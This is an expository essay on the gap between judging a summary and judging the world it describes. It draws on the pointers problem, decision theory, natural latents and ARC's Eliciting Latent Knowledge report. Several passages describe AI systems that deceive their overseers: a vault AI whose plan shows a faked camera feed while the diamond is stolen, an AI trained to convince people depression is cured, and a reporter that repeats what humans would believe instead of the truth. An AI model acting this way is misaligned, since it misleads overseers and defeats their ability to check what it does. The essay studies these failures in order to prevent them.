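# Summaries of World States Too Detailed for Humans to Judge

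## Judging a world by its description

An AI system can represent part of the world in far more detail than a person could read, such as the position of every part in a factory or the full contents of a computer's memory. People who have to decide whether that state of affairs is acceptable see only a much smaller description, such as a paragraph of text, a chart or a few images. The world state is the full, detailed condition of the thing being judged. The summary is the smaller description, and the summariser is the system that produces it. The evaluator is the person who reads the summary and gives a verdict that is meant to be about the world itself.

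*The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020), an essay on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), describes an AI that tries to find out what a person wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, and in another there is no genocide. Nobody can examine a whole world, so the person looks at some pictures and probably won't notice the killing unless the AI already treats it as worth pointing out. The person therefore ranks the two worlds about the same. A few other worlds may come with a picture of mass graves, most likely from a news broadcast, and the person ranks those low. From these rankings the AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

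Every picture in this story can be accurate, and the AI need not intend to deceive anyone.

### The impression and the raw state

Wentworth argues that a person's ranking of what they saw is not simply their preference, because people care about the actual state of things, including parts they will never see. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. A false report that the friend is happy would not give them what they want, nor would a smiling face that turned out to be a rictus grin.

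Some survey evidence on this comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, indistinguishable from the real thing, and asked whether they would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another were against plugging in. But when De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected, only 13% chose to leave for reality, which suggests that much of the original opposition came from attachment to the way things are.

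That finding weakens the philosophers' argument from the machine that contact with reality is good for the person who has it. It matters less for the question here, which is whether people care about the world beyond their own impressions. Some of those who refused to plug in said they had responsibilities to others. The encyclopedia treats such answers as a failure to follow the rules, because Nozick had stipulated that everybody else could plug in too, but they are the most relevant answers to this question. Still, the percentages change too easily to be strong evidence, and cases like the missing friend illustrate the point better.

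Scoring the world state itself, down to the last molecule, also fails as an alternative to scoring a person's impression of it. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they value other people, trees and cars. A complete list of particle positions would in principle determine whether a forest is healthy, but no one's values take such a list as input.

### World models and latent variables

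When someone looks at a tree, the eye receives a pattern of light, and the viewer infers a solid object with a back as well as a front. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity in a model that is inferred rather than observed directly. Most of what people care about is latent in this sense, and more data does not always help. Wentworth points out that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

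Latent variables are part of a world model, the internal representation that a person or machine uses to make predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites as an early version Schmidhuber's design for a control system with an extra module that predicted the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The term now covers many kinds of system. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) broadly defines a world model as a learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model need not capture everything, so a weather model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the weather.

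Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate their definition of a world model with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and a camera turns it into input for a neural network. The network computes an internal state from that input, then uses the internal state to compute commands for the motors. On their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function turns the internal state into a simplified version of the room, here the robot's place on a floor plan. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could extract a floor plan from almost anything that preserved the camera's data, and we would learn little about the network.

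Their other example, which is closer to human concerns, comes from Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the writer was pleased. The writer's mood is a latent variable that is not itself part of the text, but the network came to represent it because it helps with prediction.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a capable AI system must contain a world model. If an agent performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, in an environment it can fully observe, then its choices encode an accurate predictive model of that environment, which can be recovered from how the agent acts when given different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends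 the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that less general agents already hold enough information to recover a model. Neither proof implies that the model uses concepts a person would recognise.

Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner who picks actions to maximise expected utility, $E[u(X)]$, where $X$ stands for the variables in the person's own world model. Most of these variables are latent, and the person will never compute many of them. A world model can represent a huge world even if the person works out only the parts that a given question needs, which is how somebody can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. The utility $u(X)$ depends on the true values of the variables, but the person only ever has its expectation.

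So we should score the actual world, described in the person's concepts. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the difficulty of connecting the two. To solve it, we would have to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's world model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what it would mean for them to correspond.

The problem remains if the person judges something other than pictures. If the AI described the actions it could take and asked the person to rank them, the person would need enough processing power to foresee all the consequences and a world model accurate enough to foresee them correctly. The actions would also have to make sense in that model. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not make sense to a premodern thinker.

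### The judgement gap

Some notation makes the rest easier to discuss. Let $w$ be the world state and $z$ the machine's world model of it. (Zhu, like much of the literature, writes $s$ for the state; here $s$ is the summary.) The evaluator reads $s$ and gives a verdict $J(s)$. Let $V(w)$ be the verdict the same person would give on understanding the relevant facts of the world state, where a fact is relevant if learning it would change the verdict. The judgement gap is the difference:

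$$\text{judgement gap} = J(s) - V(w)$$

A person scoring Wentworth's two worlds out of ten might give both summaries a 7, because the pictures look equally pleasant. If the person understood the facts, they would still give the peaceful world a 7 but would give the one with the genocide a 0. The gap, which is the summary's score minus the informed score, is 0 for the first world and 7 for the second. For a yes-or-no verdict, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, a gap of 1 means the evaluator approved something they would have refused if they had understood it, and a gap of −1 means they refused something they would have approved.

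A gap can distort the ranking of worlds only if it differs from one world to the next. If every summary inflated its world's score by exactly two points, the evaluator would still choose the right world. A gap of zero doesn't show that a summary is good, because a summary that omits one disaster and one triumph may still lead to the correct score by luck.

Even Wentworth's ideal reasoner would misjudge individual worlds. Their verdict is an average over all the worlds that could have produced those pictures, and the real one may be better or worse. Over many worlds these errors cancel out, but only if the reasoner is right about how the AI picks its pictures.

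$V(w)$ has a long history in philosophy. On the full information account of well-being, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew what their options were like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who badly wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her.

David Enoch objects that the account has no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. People check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time that the watch is supposed to track. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, Enoch argues, improving a person's information makes sense only if some things are already good for them independently of their desires, in which case the desires are not what makes those things good. Sobel replies that someone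 who wants to know their favourite ice cream will clear their palate between flavours. They do this to make sure they respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier, which makes sense without any independent fact about which flavour is best.

Whether informed verdicts create value or only track it hardly matters for the judgement gap. Either way, a verdict that depended on not knowing about a genocide is a bad guide to how good a world is.

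Sobel had earlier raised a different objection that is harder to dismiss. He argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. Full information about whole lives is hard for anyone to take in, and a person's outlook changes over time, so several informed versions of them may disagree. $V(w)$ requires only the facts that would change this verdict. But nobody can know which facts those are without looking, so outside small cases we can use $V(w)$ as a standard to reason with but can't determine it directly.

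The machine can of course be wrong about the world, and then $z$ misleads everyone downstream. Leaving that aside, the gap can arise in four places:

- Translation into human concepts. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, imagines an AI that models every symptom and cause involved in depression as a web of linked variables, has no single variable for "depression", and must report to people who want depression gone and cannot follow the web.
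- Omission. The genocide never appears in the pictures.
- Wording. De Brigard's respondents faced what was meant to be the same choice between pleasure and reality, and the answer flipped when the description started them off inside the machine.
- The evaluator's own mistakes. About a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study had disregarded parts of the description, a typical case being worry about a malfunction when the text says that the machine works perfectly.

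Translation is the least familiar of these. A reporting system might translate its own information into human concepts (a direct translator), or it might give whatever answer a human observer would believe from the visible evidence (a human simulator). An evaluator who sees only that evidence may be unable to tell which one they have. Demski warns against the corresponding failure in the depression case, where the AI adopts the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured. The AI's estimate should correlate with the truth about depression, as people understand the term, rather than with people's own estimate, because otherwise training on human verdicts could reward the AI for fooling them.

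Demski also thinks people can reasonably come to trust another estimate over their own. His example is a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has already led to better treatments. Most people would take this person's word on how depressed somebody is. So the gap can be small even if the evaluator doesn't understand all of $z$, provided they have good reason to believe that the system tracks what they care about.

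### When there is no informed verdict

So far $V(w)$ has been hard to find out, but sometimes it may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, but there are no ghosts, so more facts about the world will not produce a score for their happiness.

If there are no ghosts, then no ghosts are unhappy, so the obvious response is that this is fine. Demski agrees that the simple version poses little difficulty, and builds a harder one. In it, a people's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, which is why they are honest and diligent and don't murder their relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, such a person might keep the values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop everything the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and beauty, or go through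 their values one at a time and ask which ones they would have come to hold anyway. An AI that can predict how the person will react may still be able to handle this case. It becomes difficult when the person would not trust their own reaction and would want to think it over with help. Then "the verdict the person would give on understanding the facts" could mean any of several verdicts, and the facts don't determine which one.

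Most human concepts are sounder than the concept of a ghost, and there is now some mathematics on when a concept can be recovered from another reasoner's model of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each latent accounts for the whole connection between the observables, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that latent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

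Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when it can also be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since either one trivially accounts for the connection between them, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each. Conversely, if Alice's latent can be worked out from either observable, that information is shared between them, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. It can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. Anyone who models the gas fully must therefore have the temperature somewhere in their model, under whatever name. The theorem also tolerates small errors, which matters because real concepts rarely meet its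 conditions exactly.

This is encouraging for summaries of gases. But the guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about the observables in question, and an AI is often useful because it predicts better than people do. Latents of this kind also do not always exist, and without one a good translation is possible but not guaranteed. Even a fully accurate summary could leave the ancestor-worshipper with no settled verdict to reach. When no good translation exists, Demski would rather the AI fail gracefully than use the best one available.

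## What a summary has to preserve

An official has to approve or reject a water supply that draws on 1,000 wells. In world A, every well holds 5 units of a contaminant. In world B, 999 wells hold 4 units each and the last one holds 1,004. The legal limit for any single well is 50, so the official should approve A and reject B. The average is 5 units per well in both worlds, so a summary that gives only the average can't distinguish them. A summary that gives the highest reading shows 5 for A and 1,004 for B, so an official who sees it gets both decisions right.

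A sufficient summary leaves the evaluator's decision the same as full information would. If $f$ is the rule that turns a world state into a summary, so that $s = f(w)$, then two worlds may share a summary only if they deserve the same verdict:

$$f(w) = f(w') \implies V(w) = V(w')$$

The average fails this test. The maximum passes, but it keeps more than the official needs, since readings of 60 and 1,004 both mean rejection. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, identifies the smallest summary that passes. It groups all possible worlds by the best action to take in them and reports only which group the actual world belongs to. Any coarser summary would be the same for two worlds that call for different actions, so a reader couldn't choose the right action in both. For the wells, the smallest summary is a single bit recording whether any well exceeds 50.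 Walsh presents the result as a new application of a familiar idea from decision theory.

A summary that includes a confidence figure may still leave out information the reader needs to decide what to do. Walsh imagines two situations in which a system is 90% confident of the same conclusion, but the evidence has a clean source in one and a fragile source in the other. Acting at once is worth 0.50 with the clean source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 either way. It's best to act on the clean evidence and check the fragile evidence, but a reader who sees only "90% confident" can't tell which they have. If the two situations are equally likely, that reader does best by always checking, which is worth 0.35. Knowing the source would raise the average to 0.425.

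All of this assumes that the reader knows the rule $f$ and that the summariser fixed it before looking at the wells. Picking the statistic afterwards to get a particular verdict is a different problem.

### Better for every reader

Statisticians have an older and stricter notion, the sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once we know the statistic, we can learn nothing more about the quantity from the rest of the data. If we toss a coin 1,000 times to learn its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. The number of heads is therefore enough for anyone who wants to know the bias, whatever they plan to do with the answer, whereas the highest well reading is enough only for people who care about the worst well.

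Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody. By an experiment he meant anything whose results have probabilities that depend on the true state of the world, which covers summaries too. He compared experiments in two ways:

- One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician who has it can match any expected losses that were attainable with the other.
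- One experiment is sufficient for another if we can imitate the other by taking its results and scrambling them with a random process that does not depend on the true state.

Sufficiency implies informativeness, because anyone with the better experiment could add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one. The converse is harder to prove. It implies that if no added noise can turn summary A into summary B, at least one possible decision-maker is better off with B. Blackwell could prove the converse in 1951 only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that limit on outcomes. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, state the theorem in terms of communication channels,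 where one channel is more informative than another exactly when we can reproduce the second by feeding the first's output through a further channel.

The theorem ranks the full list of well readings above both the average and the maximum, since anyone can compute either from the list. But nobody can compute the maximum from the average, or the average from the maximum, even by adding noise, so neither is better for everyone. The official who enforces the limit wants the maximum, while a downstream fishery concerned about the total amount of contaminant wants the average.

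A longer and more detailed summary can be worse for a particular evaluator, so counting bits also doesn't show which summary is better. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) discuss pairs of channels in which one carries at least as much information about its input as the other, whatever the distribution of inputs, but is worse for some decision. They show that this can happen even when the channel with less information is a version of the other that lumps some of the inputs together.

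Blackwell showed that one kind of summary preserves everything in a result that could matter to any decision, whoever makes it. The summary lists the probability of each possible state of the world, calculated from the result on the assumption that all states were equally likely beforehand. With two possible states, a single number is enough. If the possible states are all the combinations of readings from 1,000 wells, the list would be vastly longer than the readings, which would leave the evaluator worse off.

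A more modest aim is to keep whatever helps with prediction. *World models* often have access to the full history of observations alongside their internal state, so they can predict well even when that state is poor. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes training a model to write its state as text and predict from that text alone, so that a poor text leads to poor predictions. This tests how well the text supports prediction, but not whether it leads to the right verdict. If we score the text by average prediction error over all the wells, a text that omits the contaminated well loses accuracy at only one well in a thousand.

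### The price of a lost distinction

A summary that isn't sufficient may still be good enough, depending on how much the lost distinctions worsen the evaluator's decisions. Suppose one summary fits many possible worlds. Approving is worth +1 in 99% of them and −50 in the other 1%, and rejecting is always worth 0. An evaluator with full information approves only the good worlds and earns 0.99 on average. An evaluator with only the summary has to treat all these worlds alike. Approving them all earns 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 on average, which is better than the 0 from rejecting them, so the evaluator approves.

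The summary therefore costs 0.50 per decision, slightly more than half of what full information would have earned. Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. For a group $C$ of worlds that share a summary, Walsh writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\Delta(C) = \sum_{w \in C} P(w)\,\max_a U(a,w) \;-\; \max_a \sum_{w \in C} P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $U(a,w)$ is the value of action $a$ in world $w$. The first term uses the best action for each world, and the second uses the best single action for all of them.

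This summary would score 99% in an audit that counted correct verdicts. Approving is also the right choice for an evaluator who has only the summary. The regret from relying on the summary depends on how close the decision is. If a share $p$ of the worlds are bad, approving them all is worth $1 - 51p$, so the evaluator approves as long as $p$ is below about 2%, and the regret is $50p$. Above that threshold the evaluator rejects everything, and the regret is the value of the rejected good worlds, $1 - p$. The regret peaks at the threshold, where an evaluator using the summary loses almost all the value that full information would have brought.

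Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1959, deals with how short a description can be if we tolerate a certain amount of error. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) gives the standard definition. We choose a distortion measure $d(x,\hat{x})$, which is the penalty for ending up with $\hat{x}$ when the truth is $x$, and a tolerance $D$. The rate-distortion function is then the least information that keeps the expected penalty within the tolerance:

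$$R(D) = \inf_{\hat{X}:\; E[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the description carries about the truth. Someone compressing photographs might choose a $d$ that measures how much the picture has changed. For decisions, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) uses regret, which measures how far the decision taken falls short of the best one. Conversely, if a reader can take in only a limited number of bits, the theory gives the smallest expected regret that any summary of that length could achieve.

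When distortion is measured as regret, fixing the 99-to-1 example takes very few bits. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) considers an observer who sees the true states and sends a signal to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can take the best action every time only if the signal carries more bits than the entropy of the best action, which is the average uncertainty about which action is best. In the example, the best action is "approve" 99% of the time and "reject" 1% of the time, so its entropy is about 0.08 bits. A warning that almost never goes off would recover the whole 0.50, and over a long run of decisions it would use an average of less than a tenth of a bit per decision.

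When there are many possible actions, accepting a little regret also allows a shorter summary. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) points out that the information needed for a nearly best action can be small even if the exact best action would take infinitely many bits to specify. A doctor choosing a dose, for example, can do well knowing it to the nearest milligram. Walsh notes that the signal that uses the fewest bits follows a standard formula from rate-distortion theory, in which the probability of recommending an action falls exponentially with its regret, so the signal makes small mistakes fairly often but very rarely makes ruinous ones.

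Ordinary measures of fidelity don't have this property. Suppose we want the single number that best represents all the wells in world B. The mean, 5, minimises the average squared error. The median, 4, minimises the average absolute error, and the statement "every well holds 4 units" is right about 999 of the 1,000 wells. Both numbers are far below the limit. Minimising the worst error gives 504, halfway between the lowest and highest readings, and only this number would alarm the official. The official needs the sentence "one well is over the limit", even though it gives almost no information about the other 999 wells. The same concern applies to scores that grade a description of a neural network's activity by how well somebody can reconstruct the activity from it.

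Using regret instead gives the disaster its proper weight, but only if the probabilities are right. A summariser that estimates the bad worlds at 0.1% of the total, when they make up 1%, will calculate a regret of 0.05 instead of 0.50. If its tolerance is 0.1, it will leave the warning out. The probabilities of rare disasters are also the hardest to estimate.

### The circularity problem

To calculate regret, the summariser needs to know $U$, the value of each action in each world. But $U$ is what we wanted to learn from the evaluator's verdict. The summariser can't tell what to keep without knowing $U$, and if it already knew $U$, it could make the decision without asking anyone. We preferred the maximum over the average because we knew about the limit, not because of anything about the wells themselves.

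Philosophers of science have argued over a human version of this problem. Richard Rudner held that scientists make ethical value judgements when they advise policymakers, because how much evidence they need before reporting a conclusion depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that his argument was flawed but defends its conclusion, starting from a more general assumption about the form scientists must report their results in. For example, a hydrologist who has to report each well as "low", "medium" or "high" must choose the boundaries, and some boundaries will hide differences that matter to the policymaker.

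The circle is not completely closed, because a summariser with partial knowledge of the evaluator's values can make up for the rest by sending more. In the case of the wells:

| What the summariser knows about the evaluator | What it has to send |
|---|---|
| They reject if any well is above 50 | One bit |
| They care only about the worst well, but their limit is unknown | The highest reading |
| They don't care which well has which reading | All 1,000 readings, in order of size |
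| Nothing | All 1,000 readings, with the location of each |

Even the last row would be manageable for 1,000 wells, but for the contents of a computer's memory it would still leave the evaluator with too much detail to judge. Asking the evaluator beforehand what they care about lets the summariser use a higher row of the table. This works well for concerns they can name, such as a legal limit, and less well for things they would care about if they learned of them but have never thought to mention.

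### Natural latents

Another approach is to choose what to keep by looking at the structure of the world instead of anyone's values. The most developed version is Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents, the source of the earlier theorem about Alice and Bob. They call the two conditions in that theorem mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that a latent $\Lambda$ accounts for the whole connection between two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

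$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either part alone determines $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bike, whose colour we can read off from any small patch of it. The colour probably doesn't satisfy mediation, because the patches are likely to have other things in common, such as the lighting. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

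Alice's guarantee follows from the more general theorem that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. A natural latent therefore contains exactly the information the two parts share. This makes it a kind of sufficient summary, because someone who knows $\Lambda$ can predict $X_2$ as well as someone who knows every detail of $X_1$. We can say this without mentioning anyone's values.

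Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the approximate case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the same side wins both batches. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem it must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

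*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how this could help us read an AI's world model. In its example, Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a neural network with messy internals has learned to make the same predictions. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that accounts for the whole connection between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, that activity must encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. If the researcher instead finds activity that can be estimated from either set of 100 alone, it contains no information beyond the bias, and it might contain less, such as only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activity that meets both conditions is equivalent to Alice's concept of the bias, so each can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell add that the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which latents,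 which is hard.

How much this helps with summaries depends on how often natural latents exist. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* gives the example of Alice and Bob watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners, where we would hope the latent is the contents of the room. But one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* explains why by comparing two older measures of shared information. Gács and Körner's measure is the most that both sides can work out separately with certainty, and Wyner's is the least that a latent must contain to account for the whole connection between them. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and for most distributions they are not. Practical uses therefore depend on the approximate theorems, which have gaps. Wentworth and Lorell thought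 they had proved that whenever a looser, noisy kind of natural latent exists, one of the kind defined above also exists, at least approximately, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near-agreement between the two agents' predictions is not enough either. Two agents consider a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other view a tiny probability. About 50 bits of evidence would convert either agent to the other's view, so their distributions are close by a standard measure. Yet the first agent has a natural latent containing a million bits, while the second has an empty one. A commenter replied that these two agents believe they live in very different worlds, and that people and language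 models are probably not so far apart. That may well be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The post does give a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

Everyday human concepts such as cars and trees raise a further difficulty, because Wentworth and Lorell expect them to be more complicated structures built from several natural latents and have not finished working out how. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth writes that we can learn a lot from natural latents about what information needs to be passed around, but much less about how to represent it. A reader objected there that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for human minds but not for an AI, because they depend on how the mind is built. If so, the theory would be weakest for some of the things people care about most. In the discussion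 of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, another commenter wrote that people often care about things that can't be determined, even approximately, from ordinary sensor readings.

But a detail can matter a great deal without being a natural latent, even when it is simple and easy to measure. Suppose all 1,000 wells draw on one aquifer, and spills hit individual wells independently and at random. If we divide the wells into an eastern 500 and a western 500, we can estimate the general level of contamination in the aquifer from either half. Once we know that level, we can learn nothing more about one half from the other, so the level is approximately a natural latent. The well with 1,004 units fails the redundancy condition because we can't detect its contamination from the half that doesn't contain it. A summariser that reported only the natural latent would give the official a figure close to the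 typical reading and omit the well that breaks the limit.

We could instead divide the world into two samples taken from the contaminated well on successive days. The well's level is then a natural latent over those samples, and an AI and a person who agree about the samples can both have the concept. But the same is true of every other well, and of countless other pairs of observations that nobody would want to hear about. The theorem shows that these latents can be translated, but the summariser still needs to know something about the official's values to pick out the one that matters.

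## Translating a machine's world model into human concepts

Even if the official knows exactly what to ask, such as whether any well is over the limit, and the machine's world model contains the answer, the official still needs a reply that comes from that world model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to give such replies. By "latent knowledge" they mean facts that a model uses to make predictions but that people can't see in its output. In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to Wentworth's pointers problem.

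### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work out how to run all the machinery, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a predictor, a neural network that uses the footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the vault takes a given sequence of actions. People watch predicted videos and judge which outcomes look good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video people would like.

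The predicted video is the summary here. One plan might stop the robber, and another might let the robber leave with the diamond while the camera films a convincing fake. If both plans lead to the same video, they get the same verdict. On the yes-or-no scale, the judgement gap is 0 for the first plan and 1 for the second. A wide enough search for good-looking videos may find the fake without anyone intending it.

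More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after someone has tampered with it, then its calculations must take the tampering into account. The proposal therefore adds a second output to the same network, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's computation of what is happening to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would let the owner reject a plan without understanding how the theft worked.

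People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. The obvious method is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. They train the reporter on these easy cases and hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated to follow.

### Two Bayes nets

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes pointing to it. In the predictor's net, one node stands for the first part of the video, one for the actions and one for the second part. The other nodes stand for whatever the predictor uses to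 explain the video. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, works out the probabilities of everything else, and reads off the second part of the video.

The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer what else is probably true, and answer using the nodes relevant to the question.

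Nobody expects a real neural network to be this tidy. But the report looks for a training method that works however the predictor works internally, so it rules out any method that fails on a simple predictor that could exist. A reader who reviewed ARC's announcement found this worst-case standard strange and would have preferred to rank methods by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. That seems a fair objection to how the report chooses between methods, but the simple case still shows clearly what can go wrong.

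A direct translator works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. The human net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point $(x, y, z)$ in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human values covers its coordinates. If the diamond is far enough away, the human node gets the value "out of the country".

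A human simulator uses only the predictor's nodes for the two parts of the video and the actions. It runs these through a model of how people reason and gives the answer a person would give after seeing the same video and actions.

In the notation used earlier, $z$ is the machine's world model. Let $T(z)$ be its translation into human nodes, $o(z)$ the part of it that a person would get to see, and $B(o)$ what a person would believe on seeing $o$. The direct translator answers from $T(z)$ and the human simulator answers from $B(o(z))$. They give the same answers whenever

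$$T(z) = B(o(z))$$

which holds whenever a person who looks at the evidence arrives at the truth. The training set consists of exactly these cases, because they are the only ones that people can label with confidence. Here is how the two would answer the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
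| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| The robber leaves an obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

Therefore neither reporter makes errors in training, and the data gives no reason to expect one over the other. Mistaken labels favor the human simulator. If people label a good fake as the real diamond, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, and training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer.

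Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie with better data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws gets it right, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

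AI assistants could teach people more physics. However, finding explanations that people can follow may take far more computing power than training a network that only predicts well, so the predictor could still model physics better than people do. As a last resort, people could adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. That net might have no node for "diamond", in which case they could label only the video itself.

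### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues have no general definition of a correct translation. Their rough idea is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human net. In an appendix, they use the Game of Life as a case where the correct translation is beyond dispute. The game, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and all update at once in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

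The grid is the whole world in this example, so the world state is computational. The predictor has learned the grid's rules. It starts with possible histories of every cell, discards those that conflict with the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and from these numbers they have built a theory of objects. An A has 4 cells and stays still, a B has 3 and moves back and forth, and a D has 5 and moves diagonally. People describe anything confusing as "active" or "stable".

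Each lettered object is a precise pattern of cells, and a D is the pattern that enthusiasts call a glider. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator looks up the glider pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have this pattern there at that time. The human simulator converts each history into the counts that people would see, works out what they would believe on seeing those counts, and averages those beliefs.

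The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. A glider always has five live cells, but so does a boat, a pattern that never moves. A glider can take 4,000 steps to cross a square, so over a short run a steady count of five fits either pattern. Suppose the predictor is 99% sure that the pattern is a boat, while a person looking at the counts would give an 80% chance that it's a glider. The direct translator reports at most a 1% probability of a glider, and the human simulator reports 80%. When a real glider crosses into the next square, the crossing is visible in the counts and the two reporters agree. People would naturally pick crossings like this for the training set.

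A D is nothing more than that pattern of cells, so the human simulator's 80% is a factual mistake, even if translation is hard to define in general.

### Narrow elicitation

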